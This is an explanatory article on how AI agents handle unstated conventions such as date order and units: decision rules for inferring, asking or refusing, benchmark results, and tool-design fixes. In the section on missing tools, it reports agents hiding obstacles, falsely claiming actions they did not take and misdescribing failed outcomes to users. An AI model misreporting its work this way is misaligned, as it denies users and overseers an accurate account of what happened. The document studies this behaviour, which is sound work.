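The figures here are invented. In the first case, the supplier is probably British, so the agent is 90 percent sure that the invoice is due on 3 April. If the supplier meant 4 March, the payment will be 30 days late, which will cost $500. Asking costs $5 in staff time and gets the right answer 98 percent of the time. If the agent refuses, a clerk has to process the invoice by hand, which costs $25.

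In the second case, the same date appears in a note for the user's calendar, where a mistake would cost only $20. Leaving the user to enter the note costs $3.

In the third case, an agent preparing a medicine order at night must decide whether "5" means 5 mg in total or 5 mg per kilogram. It is 99 percent sure of its reading, but an overdose would do harm equal to $1 million, and nobody is available to answer. Waiting until morning costs $2,000.

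| Case | Infer | Ask | Refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's due date | 0.1 × 500 = $50 | 5 + 0.02 × 500 = $15 | $25 |
| Calendar note | 0.1 × 20 = $2 | 5 + 0.02 × 20 = $5.40 | $3 |
| Dose | 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000 | Not possible | $2,000 |

The agent should ask about the invoice's due date, because asking costs $5 and saves $40 on average. It would have to be more than 97 percent sure of the date to infer it instead. If it can't reach anyone, it should leave the invoice to the clerk.

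The agent should infer the date of the calendar note, although its evidence about the date is no better, because a question would save only $1.60 and the threshold for inferring drops to 73 percent. An agent's ask rate, the share of tasks in which it asks the user at least one question, is therefore hard to judge without knowing the stakes of those tasks.

The agent should refuse to order the dose, even though it is surer of that reading than of the others. With p at 0.99, refusing is the right choice if an overdose is more than 100 times as bad as waiting until morning, and people can judge that without assigning a monetary value to a patient's injury.

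If a doctor were on call, charged $50 per consultation and gave the right answer 99.9 percent of the time, asking would cost $1,050 on average, less than refusing. Of that, $1,000 is the expected loss from a wrong answer, so with stakes this high, improving the doctor's accuracy could save far more than lowering the fee.

### Cheaper options

Looking up the convention can cost less than asking. The supplier's older invoices may include a date such as 25/03/2026, which shows that the day comes first. Suppose a search costs 10 cents and has a 60 percent chance of finding such evidence, which is as reliable as a person's answer. If the agent asks only when the search fails, its average cost is $0.10 + 0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $15 = $12.10, compared with $15 for asking straight away.

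Sometimes one action is acceptable under both readings. Paying by 4 March meets either deadline, but if the bill was due on 3 April, the money leaves the account 30 days early. On a $10,000 invoice, with interest at 5 percent, that costs about $41. The April reading is correct nine times in ten, so paying early costs $37 on average, and asking is better. On a $1,000 invoice the average is under $4, so paying early costs less than asking.

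An agent may do better to act on the less likely reading if a mistake would then be much easier to undo. In the earlier example of the $42 refund, suppose the agent is 90 percent sure the payment tool counts in cents. If it sends 4200, there is a 10 percent chance that the customer receives $4,158 too much, an average loss of $416. If it sends 42, there is a 90 percent chance that the customer gets only 42 cents and the agent has to send the other $41.58. If that second refund costs $5 in fees and confusion, the average loss is $4.50. Sending 42 also tests which unit the tool uses, provided the agent then checks the payment record to see how much money moved.

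An agent can also act and state its assumption, for example by reporting that it has scheduled the payment for 3 April. If d is the chance that the user notices a wrong reading in time to prevent the loss, the expected loss is (1 − p)(1 − d)L. For the invoice, that is 50 × (1 − d), which falls below the $15 cost of asking only if users catch more than 70 percent of the errors. Stating the assumption suits the calendar note better, since it costs almost nothing and can reduce the $2 expected loss. The agent should write the month as a word, because a user who sees 03/04/2026 may read it in their own convention and miss the error.

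Stating an assumption after the fact doesn't help when an action is hard to reverse, as with the tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away.

### Chow's reject option and Horvitz's email assistant

The choice between inferring and refusing also arises in pattern recognition, where systems sort inputs such as scanned letters into categories. A system that can reject doubtful inputs makes fewer errors but leaves more inputs unsorted. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for balancing the two.

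*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the cost-based version of this rule, which assigns one loss to a wrong category and another to abstaining. The system should abstain when the expected loss from classifying is higher. In the notation above, it should refuse when (1 − p)L > h. A rejected input often goes to a person, and h is then the cost of that person's time, as with the clerk and the invoice.

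In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research added the option of asking. The paper describes LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them related to scheduling. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

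Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes, since the program either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants it to or doesn't. Let a be how much worse an unwanted action is than leaving the user alone, and b how much better a wanted action is than doing nothing. Acting then beats doing nothing when

probability that the user wants help > a ÷ (a + b)

A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted appointment and less useful than a wanted one. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the user wants the appointment falls between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the system does nothing, and above the upper one, it acts without asking. Users could set both thresholds themselves.

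LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted anything at all, so a low probability was a reason to do nothing. When an invoice has an ambiguous due date, somebody wants the invoice paid under either reading, so low confidence is a reason to ask. Doing nothing would leave the invoice unpaid.

Horvitz's LookOut interpreted "tomorrow" relative to the date on which the sender wrote the message, so in yesterday's email the word meant today. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. When it guessed, it showed the appointment for the user to correct before saving.

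LookOut also tried to make its questions less disruptive by timing them. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before they were ready for help, found that the time rose with the length of the message, and had LookOut wait longer when messages were longer. He did not report how often LookOut's choices to act, ask or wait were right, so the paper is better evidence for the reasoning behind those choices than for how well they worked.

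### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes the behaviour the company wants from its models, told them to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It treated wrong medication doses separately, as an example of the errors a model can make even when it understands the task. A unit mismatch doesn't clearly belong to either group. The San Francisco resident knew what dose she wanted but made a wrong assumption about the field she typed it into.

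OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the side effects of their actions. Under the decision rule, this means inferring more often and keeping L small.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, the model should state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when something is unclear or sensitive or an action would be costly. For example, an agent may pay invoices automatically but should ask before paying one whose bank details have changed.

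According to KIberblick, the revision also tells models not to treat a one-off request from an earlier conversation as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and never to let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. An agent might see one US-style date and assume that the user always puts the month first, but if the developer's instructions say that all dates are day-first, the agent has to follow them.

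In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with the old one. He reports that models should try to cover every reading of an ambiguous request where possible, and should seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The bank-details example has this weakness because changed details are a familiar sign of fraud and give the agent an obvious reason to stop, whereas an invoice dated 03/04/2026 looks normal.

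Two of the changes Mowshowitz describes affect how an agent should estimate L. Users can now explicitly override the guidance on controlling side effects. He regrets this, though he notes an argument that it changes little in practice. Models must also treat the side effects of their actions as real unless told otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. Without this rule, an agent that believed it was in a simulation could set L to zero and never ask.

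Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and priorities the company wants its Claude models to have, including being exceptionally helpful while avoiding unsafe or unethical actions. Its factors for weighing a possible harm include how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, and whether it could be reversed. Likelihood corresponds to 1 − p, while severity and reversibility correspond to L. The list covers requests that could lead to harm in general, so the model has to work out for itself how to apply it to an unstated unit.

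As KIberblick points out, OpenAI concedes that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so the guidance is evidence of what developers want rather than of what agents do.

### Objections to the rule

The calculation depends on p, but a model may be badly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Suppose an agent reports 99 percent confidence in its due dates but gets only 90 percent right. It will clear the 97 percent threshold, infer, and lose $50 on average when a question would have cost $15. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of input. A developer could set one threshold for dates and another for currencies, depending on how overconfident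 the agent is about each.

The developer can also estimate p from past results instead of the model's stated confidence. If the agent got 100 similar due dates right in a row, it is probably right more than 97 percent of the time, because an agent with a 3 percent error rate would get 100 in a row right less than 5 percent of the time. A company that pays many invoices could soon collect this evidence. For the dose, inferring would be justified only if the agent were right more than 99.8 percent of the time, and showing that would take about 1,500 cases without an error.

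An agent that never notices the second reading behaves as if p were 1, so neither better calibration nor a different threshold will make it ask. For dates, ordinary code can compensate by flagging every date that would mean a different day if its day and month were swapped.

Another objection is that an agent may repeat one wrong reading across thousands of calls. This is a reason to ask sooner, because a single answer can settle the convention for a whole batch. If a supplier or a calendar program uses the same date order every time, asking once about N values beats inferring when

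c < N(q − p)L

A question about one calendar note isn't worth $5, but a question that settles four notes saves $6.40.

Repeating an inference can also change the risk without changing the average loss. If the agent infers the due dates of 1,000 invoices and its errors are independent, it will get about 100 wrong and lose around $50,000. If all the invoices come from one supplier, there is a 10 percent chance that it gets every date wrong and loses $500,000. The average is $50,000 in both cases, but a firm might survive the smaller loss and not the larger one. A wrong answer to the agent's question would also affect every invoice from that supplier, so the agent should process a few and confirm the result before it does the rest.

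Users who are asked often may also answer carelessly, just as the San Francisco doctors dismissed warnings because of alert fatigue. For the invoice, asking is not worthwhile if q falls below 91 percent. If users approve whatever date the agent suggests, q falls to p, and each question costs $5 with no benefit.

The cost of a question should therefore include its effect on later answers. If a needless question about a calendar note makes the user's next answer about an invoice 1 percentage point less reliable, the cost of the question doubles, because it rises by 0.01 × $500 = $5. This strengthens the case for inferring when little is at stake.

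An answer that contradicts the agent's evidence is also less reliable than q suggests. If the agent is 90 percent sure and answers are right 98 percent of the time, independently of the agent's own errors, the two will disagree in 11.6 percent of cases. The agent is right and the answer wrong in 1.8 percent of all cases, so about 15.5 percent of contradicting answers are mistaken. Acting on such an answer has an expected loss of about $78, so it is worth spending $5 to ask someone else.

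Users may not know the convention either. A customer who wants a refund doesn't know whether the shop's payment program counts in cents, so if the agent asks, the customer can only guess. With q at 50 percent, the agent would do better to trust its own reading. It should ask how much money the customer expects to get back, which the customer knows, and look up the program's unit elsewhere.

People should also be able to answer that they don't know. Suppose that 30 percent of the staff who receive questions about due dates don't know which date order the supplier uses. If they guess, q falls to about 84 percent and asking costs $87 on average, more than inferring. If they say they don't know and the agent passes those invoices to the clerk, the average cost is 5 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 10 = $19.50.

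Even someone who knows the subject can answer in the wrong convention, as the Montreal fueller did when the Air Canada crew asked for the specific gravity. The agent should word its question so that the answer shows which convention applies, for example by asking whether the payment is due on 3 April or 4 March.

Refusing also does harm, which is easy to underestimate because a delayed treatment attracts less attention than an overdose. The agent was right to refuse the dose only because the harm of waiting until morning was just $2,000. If the patient had a dangerous infection and the harm of waiting was $50,000, inferring would be the better choice, with an expected harm of $10,000. Even then, a 1 percent chance of an overdose would be a strong reason to keep trying to reach a doctor.

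An agent can reduce the harm by refusing only the part of the task that depends on the convention. It could prepare the rest of the medicine order, leave the dose blank, and alert the ward to both readings. If it only records the problem in a log, the staff may not learn until noon that the patient is still waiting, and h will be higher than the agent assumed.

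## Experiments on whether agents ask, assume or stop

The decision rule for inferring, asking or refusing helps an agent only if it notices that it has a choice. Researchers have tested how agents handle underspecified requests, which lack information needed to choose the right action or can be read in several ways. Most of these tests concern unclear goals, missing data sources and unstated rules, but a few of their examples involve conventions.

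### How often agents ask

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each through 100 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The models would probably ask less in ordinary use, because the prompt warned them that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it.

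*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 74 web tasks, such as finding information or booking a trip. A language model played the users. It reworded each task as a particular kind of person might, often leaving something out, and answered the agent's questions. The table shows how often five of the models asked at least one question.

| Model | Finding information, reworded | Taking an action, reworded | Taking an action, original wording |
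| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 27.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | 25.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

The models asked more often before taking an action, when a mistake can be more serious. But many of these questions were only requests for confirmation. On action tasks, agents asked in 78 percent of runs when the user had said they wanted to review the work first, and in 16 percent when the user had told the agent to go ahead.

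A high ask rate doesn't show that an agent is good at noticing missing information. Only 24 percent of the 609 questions the nine models asked were about something the user had left out. Another 53 percent were about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to the task's requirements.

These rates come from simulations, so they don't show how often agents ask real customers, who may ignore a question or take a day to answer.

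### Missing and ambiguous information

Information is missing when the request omits a key requirement, and ambiguous when the request includes it but allows several reasonable readings. A price with no currency is missing its unit, while a price in "dollars" from a company that trades in both Canada and the United States has an ambiguous one.

For *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and wrote six unclear versions of each, making the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and carry out its tool calls.

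Nobody answered the agents' questions. Instead, the researchers estimated what answers would have achieved. They replaced the result of each run that asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimated gain is therefore

share of runs that asked × (average success with the complete request − average success in the runs that asked)

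This assumes that the user supplies all the missing information and that the agent then works as well as if it had known it from the start, so the real gains could be smaller.

| Unclear part | Form | Task finished | Finished without breaking a rule | Estimated gain from answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | None |
| Goal | Ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 6.6 points |
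| Goal | Missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context | Ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 6.6 points |
| Context | Missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints | Ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 3.1 points |
| Constraints | Missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

Missing information did more damage than ambiguous information in all three areas. Answers to an agent's questions could also help more when information was missing, especially when the goal was missing, because an agent that doesn't know what to produce has an obvious reason to ask.

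The agents had no such reason when constraints were missing. They finished as many tasks as they did with the complete request, but in every finished run they broke a rule they had not been told about. Answers could have helped only in the few runs where agents asked. With answers, the estimated share of runs in which agents obeyed the rules rises from 4.7 to 9.4 percent. The estimate assumes that agents obeyed the rules in almost every run where they asked, so they must have asked in roughly 5 to 10 percent of runs.

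A missing convention probably affects agents more like a missing constraint than a missing goal. An agent that doesn't know whether a payment tool takes amounts in cents or dollars can still send `refund(amount: 4200)` and receive a confirmation. If the comparison holds, agents would seldom ask users about conventions, so users' answers would prevent few mismatches.

The harness also affects how often a model asks. Averaged over the five models, the ask rate on unclear requests was 26.6 percent in a harness called NullClaw and between 8.5 and 10.7 percent in the other three. Developers can't assume that an ask rate measured in one harness will hold in another.

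### Assumptions that agents don't mention

An agent that doesn't ask for clarification may still have noticed a missing detail and chosen an interpretation. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, checked for this in three research agents, which search for documents and write long reports. They removed details from research questions and sorted the responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing. The table covers one set of questions from which they removed as much detail as possible.

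| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

When the researchers removed only the question's scope, such as its period or place, GPT-5.4 asked in just 1.7 percent of cases and showed no sign of noticing in 93.1 percent. This kind of omission is closer to a convention mismatch, in which a single small detail is usually missing. Removing the scope lowered GPT-5.4's average score for meeting the user's needs from 0.61 to 0.47 on the same set of questions.

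In the two sets of questions where Wen and colleagues could check citations, the cited documents supported the agents' claims about as often as before. Checking the sources would therefore not have shown a reader that the report answered a different question.

Stating an assumption didn't improve the reports. In three of the four kinds of underspecified question, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that showed no sign of noticing the ambiguity. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may have stated assumptions mainly where the user's intent was hardest to guess. The test also left out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it.

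The agents seem to have filled many gaps from their training. When a question contained less detail, more of their search terms came from neither the question nor the documents they had already found. An agent that filled in a date order the same way would probably use the order most common in its training text.

The kinds of missing detail were based on two weeks of real conversations between three junior researchers and DR Tulu. In 176 of the 203 cases where someone reworded a question after an unsatisfactory answer, the final version included information missing from the first. These cases show what people leave out but not how often, because they exclude questions that worked the first time.

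### When an answer still helps

Gulati and colleagues also tested how the value of an answer changes as an agent works. They used 84 tasks from LHAW, a benchmark that removes information from long tasks and sorts the gaps into three classes:

- **Outcome-critical** gaps cause the agent to fail.
- **Divergent** gaps lead to a valid result that the user didn't intend.
- **Benign** gaps do no harm, because the agent succeeds anyway.

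Most convention mismatches would be divergent. If a user asks for a room on 07/08/2026, meaning 7 August, and the agent books 8 July, the booking is valid but wrong. If the date were 08/08/2026, the gap would be benign, because both readings give the same day.

To test timing alone, the researchers removed the question tool and had the user volunteer the missing information at a set point, defined relative to the number of steps the model had needed with the complete request. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, for two of the three task collections. "Goal" means what to produce, and "input" means which data to use.

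| When the information arrived | Goal, tool tasks | Input, tool tasks | Goal, code repair | Input, code repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the original request | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
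| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On tool tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, and learning it late was no better than never learning it. Delay did less harm when inputs were missing, perhaps because agents can find some of them by exploring. On code repair, even a very late answer was better than none.

The paper's summary states that information arriving after the midpoint makes results worse than never asking, but the figures don't support such a general claim. The clearest example is tool tasks, with 25 percent for late inputs and 33 percent for no answer. That column covers only 28 task-model pairs, so the difference amounts to about two of them. Answers had a statistically significant benefit only for outcome-critical gaps, and only when they arrived within the first 30 percent of the steps. The test therefore provides little evidence about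 timing for divergent gaps, which include most convention mismatches.

Two of the study's examples do involve conventions. In one, a user wanted data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", meaning CSV, a plain-text table format. Without that detail, the models produced JSON. When they were given it halfway through the task, two of the three had to discard several steps of work. When they were given it 90 percent of the way through, all three had already finished in the wrong format. In the other example, a budget report was supposed to give all figures in thousands. Agents that were told this halfway through rescaled their figures, which sometimes introduced rounding errors.

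In both examples, the agent could redo the work. But an answer about the convention is useless after an irreversible payment. An agent should therefore find out which convention applies before its first irreversible action, whether that comes early or late in the task.

The models in the office sessions asked rather late when the choice was left to them. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. Claude completed 11 percent of its sessions and GPT-5.2 only 3 percent, although GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that Claude's questions were better.

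### Questions that led to wrong answers

In one PersonaCUABench task, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website's data was for 2024, and all four runs failed. When it received the original request instead, the agent asked nothing and succeeded.

The question was reasonable, but the simulated users apparently invented an answer. Across the test, 78 percent of their answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9 percent contradicted it. A real customer would usually know which year they meant, so the test probably understates the value of asking. But the agent could have found the year on the website, a better source than any of the four users.

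Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its average completion score on the reworded requests barely changed, from 43.4 to 42.1 percent. On the 36 action tasks with the original, complete instructions, the score fell from 58.3 to 47.2 percent. Five tasks that had succeeded now failed, and one that had failed now succeeded. In the five new failures, the simulated user added a condition that wasn't in the instructions, such as a different year, and the agent followed it. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few tasks, but the five failures show how an unnecessary question can lead an agent to fail a task that was already clear.

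A question is also useless if the user can't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found that removing information from software bug reports cut an agent's success rate from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. They then compared questions that users could probably answer with ones they probably couldn't, judging this by whether the full report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to concern things the user had seen, such as the web address in an error message. Few users would know the answer to a question about the internal state of the program's cache manager.

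Researchers trained a small model to prefer questions that were both relevant and answerable. The agent it assisted fixed as many bugs when this model asked the questions as when GPT-5 did, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

### Missing tools and unreported obstacles

Sometimes an agent should stop because it can't do what the user wants. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested this with a simulated in-car voice assistant. In 90 tasks, a tool, one of its arguments or part of its results was missing, so the right response was to admit the limitation. In another 50, the request was ambiguous. The agent had to look first for evidence such as a stored preference, and ask the driver only if it found none. Asking when the answer was already available counted as a failure.

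The best models handled 60 percent of the impossible tasks and 46 percent of the ambiguous ones correctly in all three attempts. GPT-5 solved 68 percent of the ambiguous tasks at least once but only 36 percent in all three attempts, so a single successful test would be weak evidence that an agent will handle a convention consistently.

The researchers examined the failures of GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 by hand. On ambiguous tasks, about 90 percent of GPT-5's failures came from acting before it had gathered the available information. On impossible tasks, about 70 percent came from hiding an obstacle. For example, the rules required the assistant to check the weather before opening the sunroof. When GPT-5 couldn't perform a required check like this, it often continued without telling the driver. GPT-4.1 more often made a false claim outright, and in about 40 percent of its failures it reported doing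 something it hadn't done.

Newer models still give inaccurate reports. Li and colleagues examined the runs that scored lower with a reworded request than with the original. On action tasks, the agent's final message misdescribed the outcome in 26 percent of these runs across all nine models, in 14 percent for GPT-6 Astra and in 6 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. On information tasks, it did so in 45 percent across all nine models, in 12 percent for GPT-6 Astra and in 24 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

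In one run, a user asked for a trip without giving the year. Gemini 3.8 Flash assumed 2025, and the booking failed at the passenger form. The agent told the user that it had arranged the checkout, which hid the failure from the only person who could have supplied the year.

### Gaps in requests that look complete

These tests probably overstate how often agents would ask about conventions. Most of the gaps were in the user's request, and many left the agent without something it needed. A customer who asks for a $42 refund has left nothing out, because the unstated convention belongs to the payment tool. An agent could learn to check every request for missing details and still send the wrong number to the tool. AM-BENCH changed some tool descriptions as well as requests, but it didn't isolate units or date orders.

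Some evidence suggests that agents can recognise a familiar choice of convention. In one of the office sessions, GPT-5.2 asked, "Should I use the FY25 Q1 data or the calendar year Q1?" Companies' financial years often differ from the calendar year, and the two labels make the choice easy to see. The date 03/04/2026 has no label to show whether it means 3 April or 4 March, and none of these studies measured how often an agent would question it.

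### Training agents to ask when it pays

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, trained agents to ask only when the answer was likely to improve the result. Suppose an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive would help it choose, but asking which airline the user prefers would only reveal a preference that doesn't affect the choice.

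During training, the researchers stopped a task at some point and continued it in two ways, with the same hidden user goal. In one continuation the agent first asked a particular question, and in the other it carried on as it normally would. They ran the continuations several times and calculated

value of asking = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

The results included any penalty that the test imposed for questions, so a positive value meant that the benefit of asking outweighed the penalty, as in the decision rule. The researchers trained a second model to predict this value from the conversation. After training, the agent asked the question with the highest predicted value, but only if that value was above zero. The researchers kept measuring the value of questions as training continued, because an agent gains more from answers as it gets better at using them.

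When applied to Qwen3-4B, a small model, the method had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. It beat the best alternative by 13.2 percentage points in a travel-planning test and by 6.5 points in a test of recognising underspecified requests.

CLEAT chooses from a list of possible questions that a separate component prepares. If that component doesn't identify 03/04/2026 as ambiguous, the list won't include a question about date order, and the agent can't learn how useful that question is. Code that detects such dates could add the question. The training tasks would also need to penalise the wrong reading. If they accepted either reading, as *Date Fragments* does, the agent would learn that asking about date order never improves its score.

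## Interface measures that state or check the convention

An agent that doesn't notice an unstated convention won't ask about it, however well it has learned when questions are useful. Tool developers can make the convention harder to miss, or check the value after the agent sends it. They can put the unit or format into the value, put the unit into the argument's name, write the tool's code with types that track units, or test whether the value makes sense.

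### Values that carry their convention

A tool for paying invoices could define its arguments like this:

```json
"due_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
"amount": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "minor_units": {"type": "integer"},
    "currency": {"enum": ["USD", "JPY", "KWD"]}
  },
  "required": ["minor_units", "currency"]
}
```

JSON Schema's "date" format uses the year-month-day order of ISO 8601, the international standard for dates and times, so 3 April 2026 is 2026-04-03. Readers are unlikely to take this for 4 March because hardly anyone puts the day straight after the year. ISO 8601 also permits less familiar forms, such as 2026-W14-5 for the Friday of week 14. RFC 3339, the internet standard that JSON Schema's date formats follow, permits fewer forms and requires timestamps to include the offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), as in 2026-04-03T09:00:00+01:00.

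A correct format doesn't help if the agent has already misread the date. An agent that reads 03/04/2026 on a British invoice as 4 March instead of 3 April will send 2026-03-04, which is valid. The error is then harder to find, because 2026-03-04 doesn't show that the original was ambiguous. A second argument for the date as printed would preserve that evidence. Validators may also accept dates in other formats, because recent versions of JSON Schema treat "format" as an annotation by default, rather than a rule to enforce.

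A UTC offset identifies one moment but doesn't specify the local clock rules. If a program repeats a 09:00+01:00 London meeting every week, the meeting moves to 8 am when the clocks go back in October. The program needs the name of the time zone to avoid this.

Formats that suit programs can also be hard for models to use. Shutler (2026), in *Why LLMs get dates and times wrong (and how to fix it)*, describes a scheduling agent built by the company Cronofy. Users saw labels such as "Thursday at 11am", while the agent received only UTC timestamps. When a user chose "Thursday at eleven", the agent often picked the wrong day or a time several hours away. The errors followed no pattern, whereas a mistake in time zone arithmetic would have produced a constant error. Cronofy's tool now returns each timestamp with a local-time label. Its code also marks each event as past, in progress or future,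 because at 11 am the agent couldn't reliably tell that a 9 am meeting had already happened. Shutler reports that both changes helped but gives no figures.

ISO 4217 gives each currency a three-letter code and specifies its number of decimal places: two for the US dollar, none for the yen and three for the Kuwaiti dinar. tianpan.co recommends sending the code with a whole number of the currency's smallest unit, because this forces the agent to choose a currency and avoids rounding errors. An agent can still send 42, which means 42 cents in this format, when it intends $42.

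Grouping the amount and currency into one object may cause errors. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, rewrote the same tools in many equivalent ways. When they merged functions into larger tools and nested the arguments, success fell by 19 to 73 percentage points for every model they evaluated on that version. Grouping two fields is a far smaller change, so the loss will probably be smaller, but developers should test it with the model they use.

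The Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM) assigns machine-readable codes to medical and scientific units, such as mg, ug for micrograms and mg/kg. Units that share an everyday name get different codes, so the US gallon is [gal_us] and the British gallon is [gal_br]. With these codes, a program can convert ug to mg and reject mg/kg where it expects mg. However, a code records only the unit that a person or a default setting selected, and in the San Francisco and Las Vegas overdoses that unit was wrong. UCUM also doesn't identify the ingredient. A writer can name it in a comment, as in mg{trimethoprim}, but software that follows the standard ignores the comment when comparing units.

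A unit argument works best when the tool requires it. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a weather tool requires a location but makes the unit, Celsius or Fahrenheit, optional. An agent that leaves out the unit gets the tool's default, which may not be the unit the agent assumes.

Agents can also report a value in its original unit and leave the conversion to code. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads numbers from graphs in physics papers. One graph showed the square of the quantity the system needed. Sometimes the model and the program both took the square root, and sometimes neither did. Either mistake made the result wrong by a factor of about 100 million. The researchers then required the model to return the plotted values and name the quantity they represent, and had the program do the conversion.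 The error for that physics paper fell to about 10 percent.

### The unit in the argument name

Renaming an argument is the cheapest of these measures:

```json
"amount_cents": {
  "type": "integer",
  "description": "Refund in US cents. 4200 means $42.00."
}
```

tianpan.co gives a plausible reason why this should work. A model may have read the description thousands of words earlier, but it has to write "amount_cents" immediately before it writes the number. The blog applies the same reasoning to defaults. A default of "timeout: 30" could mean seconds or milliseconds, while "timeout_ms: 30000" shows the agent which unit to use.

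Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends unambiguous argument names, such as "user_id" instead of "user", but doesn't discuss units or report a test of them. Anthropic's developer documentation treats clear descriptions as most important and suggests adding sample inputs where the format matters.

Tool descriptions are often wrong or incomplete. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 Model Context Protocol servers and found thousands with incorrect explanations of arguments or no description of what the tool returns. A name can also become wrong, for example if a developer switches the program from cents to dollars but keeps the name "amount_cents".

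Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, accidentally ran the closest thing to a test of units. A model received loan applications with the amount in a field called "amount_minor". When the prompt didn't say that this meant euro cents, the model declined 11 of 20 ordinary applications because the amounts seemed inconsistent. In ten of those cases, it had read cents as euros. When the prompt stated the unit, the model declined none for this reason. The field name stayed the same, so the result shows the value of stating the unit in the prompt. It also suggests that "minor" is too vague a label.

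Other experiments show that argument names do affect models' choices. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) gave five models a choice between two email tools that differed in one argument name. When one tool used "to" and the other used "recipient_id", the models chose the "recipient_id" tool 1 to 10 percent of the time. When "receiver" replaced "recipient_id", they chose that tool 35 to 51 percent of the time. They apparently took "recipient_id" to mean that the tool needed an identifier.

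Misleading names are harmful because models pay attention to names. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model misjudged the top of a range in a piece of code about 87 percent of the time when the arguments were named "max" and "min", and about 20 percent of the time when they were named "range" and "offset".

Unfamiliar names can also cause errors. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that three models followed a tool's schema less often when labels such as "p1" and "p2" replaced the argument names. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how strongly models favour certain argument names when they haven't seen the schema. The stronger this bias, the more errors the models made when the tool used different names or types, with a correlation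 of 0.50 to 0.64 for errors in names but only 0.30 to 0.38 for errors in values. "amount_cents" is an ordinary name in programming, so it probably carries little of this risk.

None of these experiments tested whether the number is right more often with the name "amount_cents" than with "amount", so the recommendation to put the unit in the name rests on reasoning rather than a direct test. Doing so takes so little effort that a developer designing a new tool hardly needs to wait for one.

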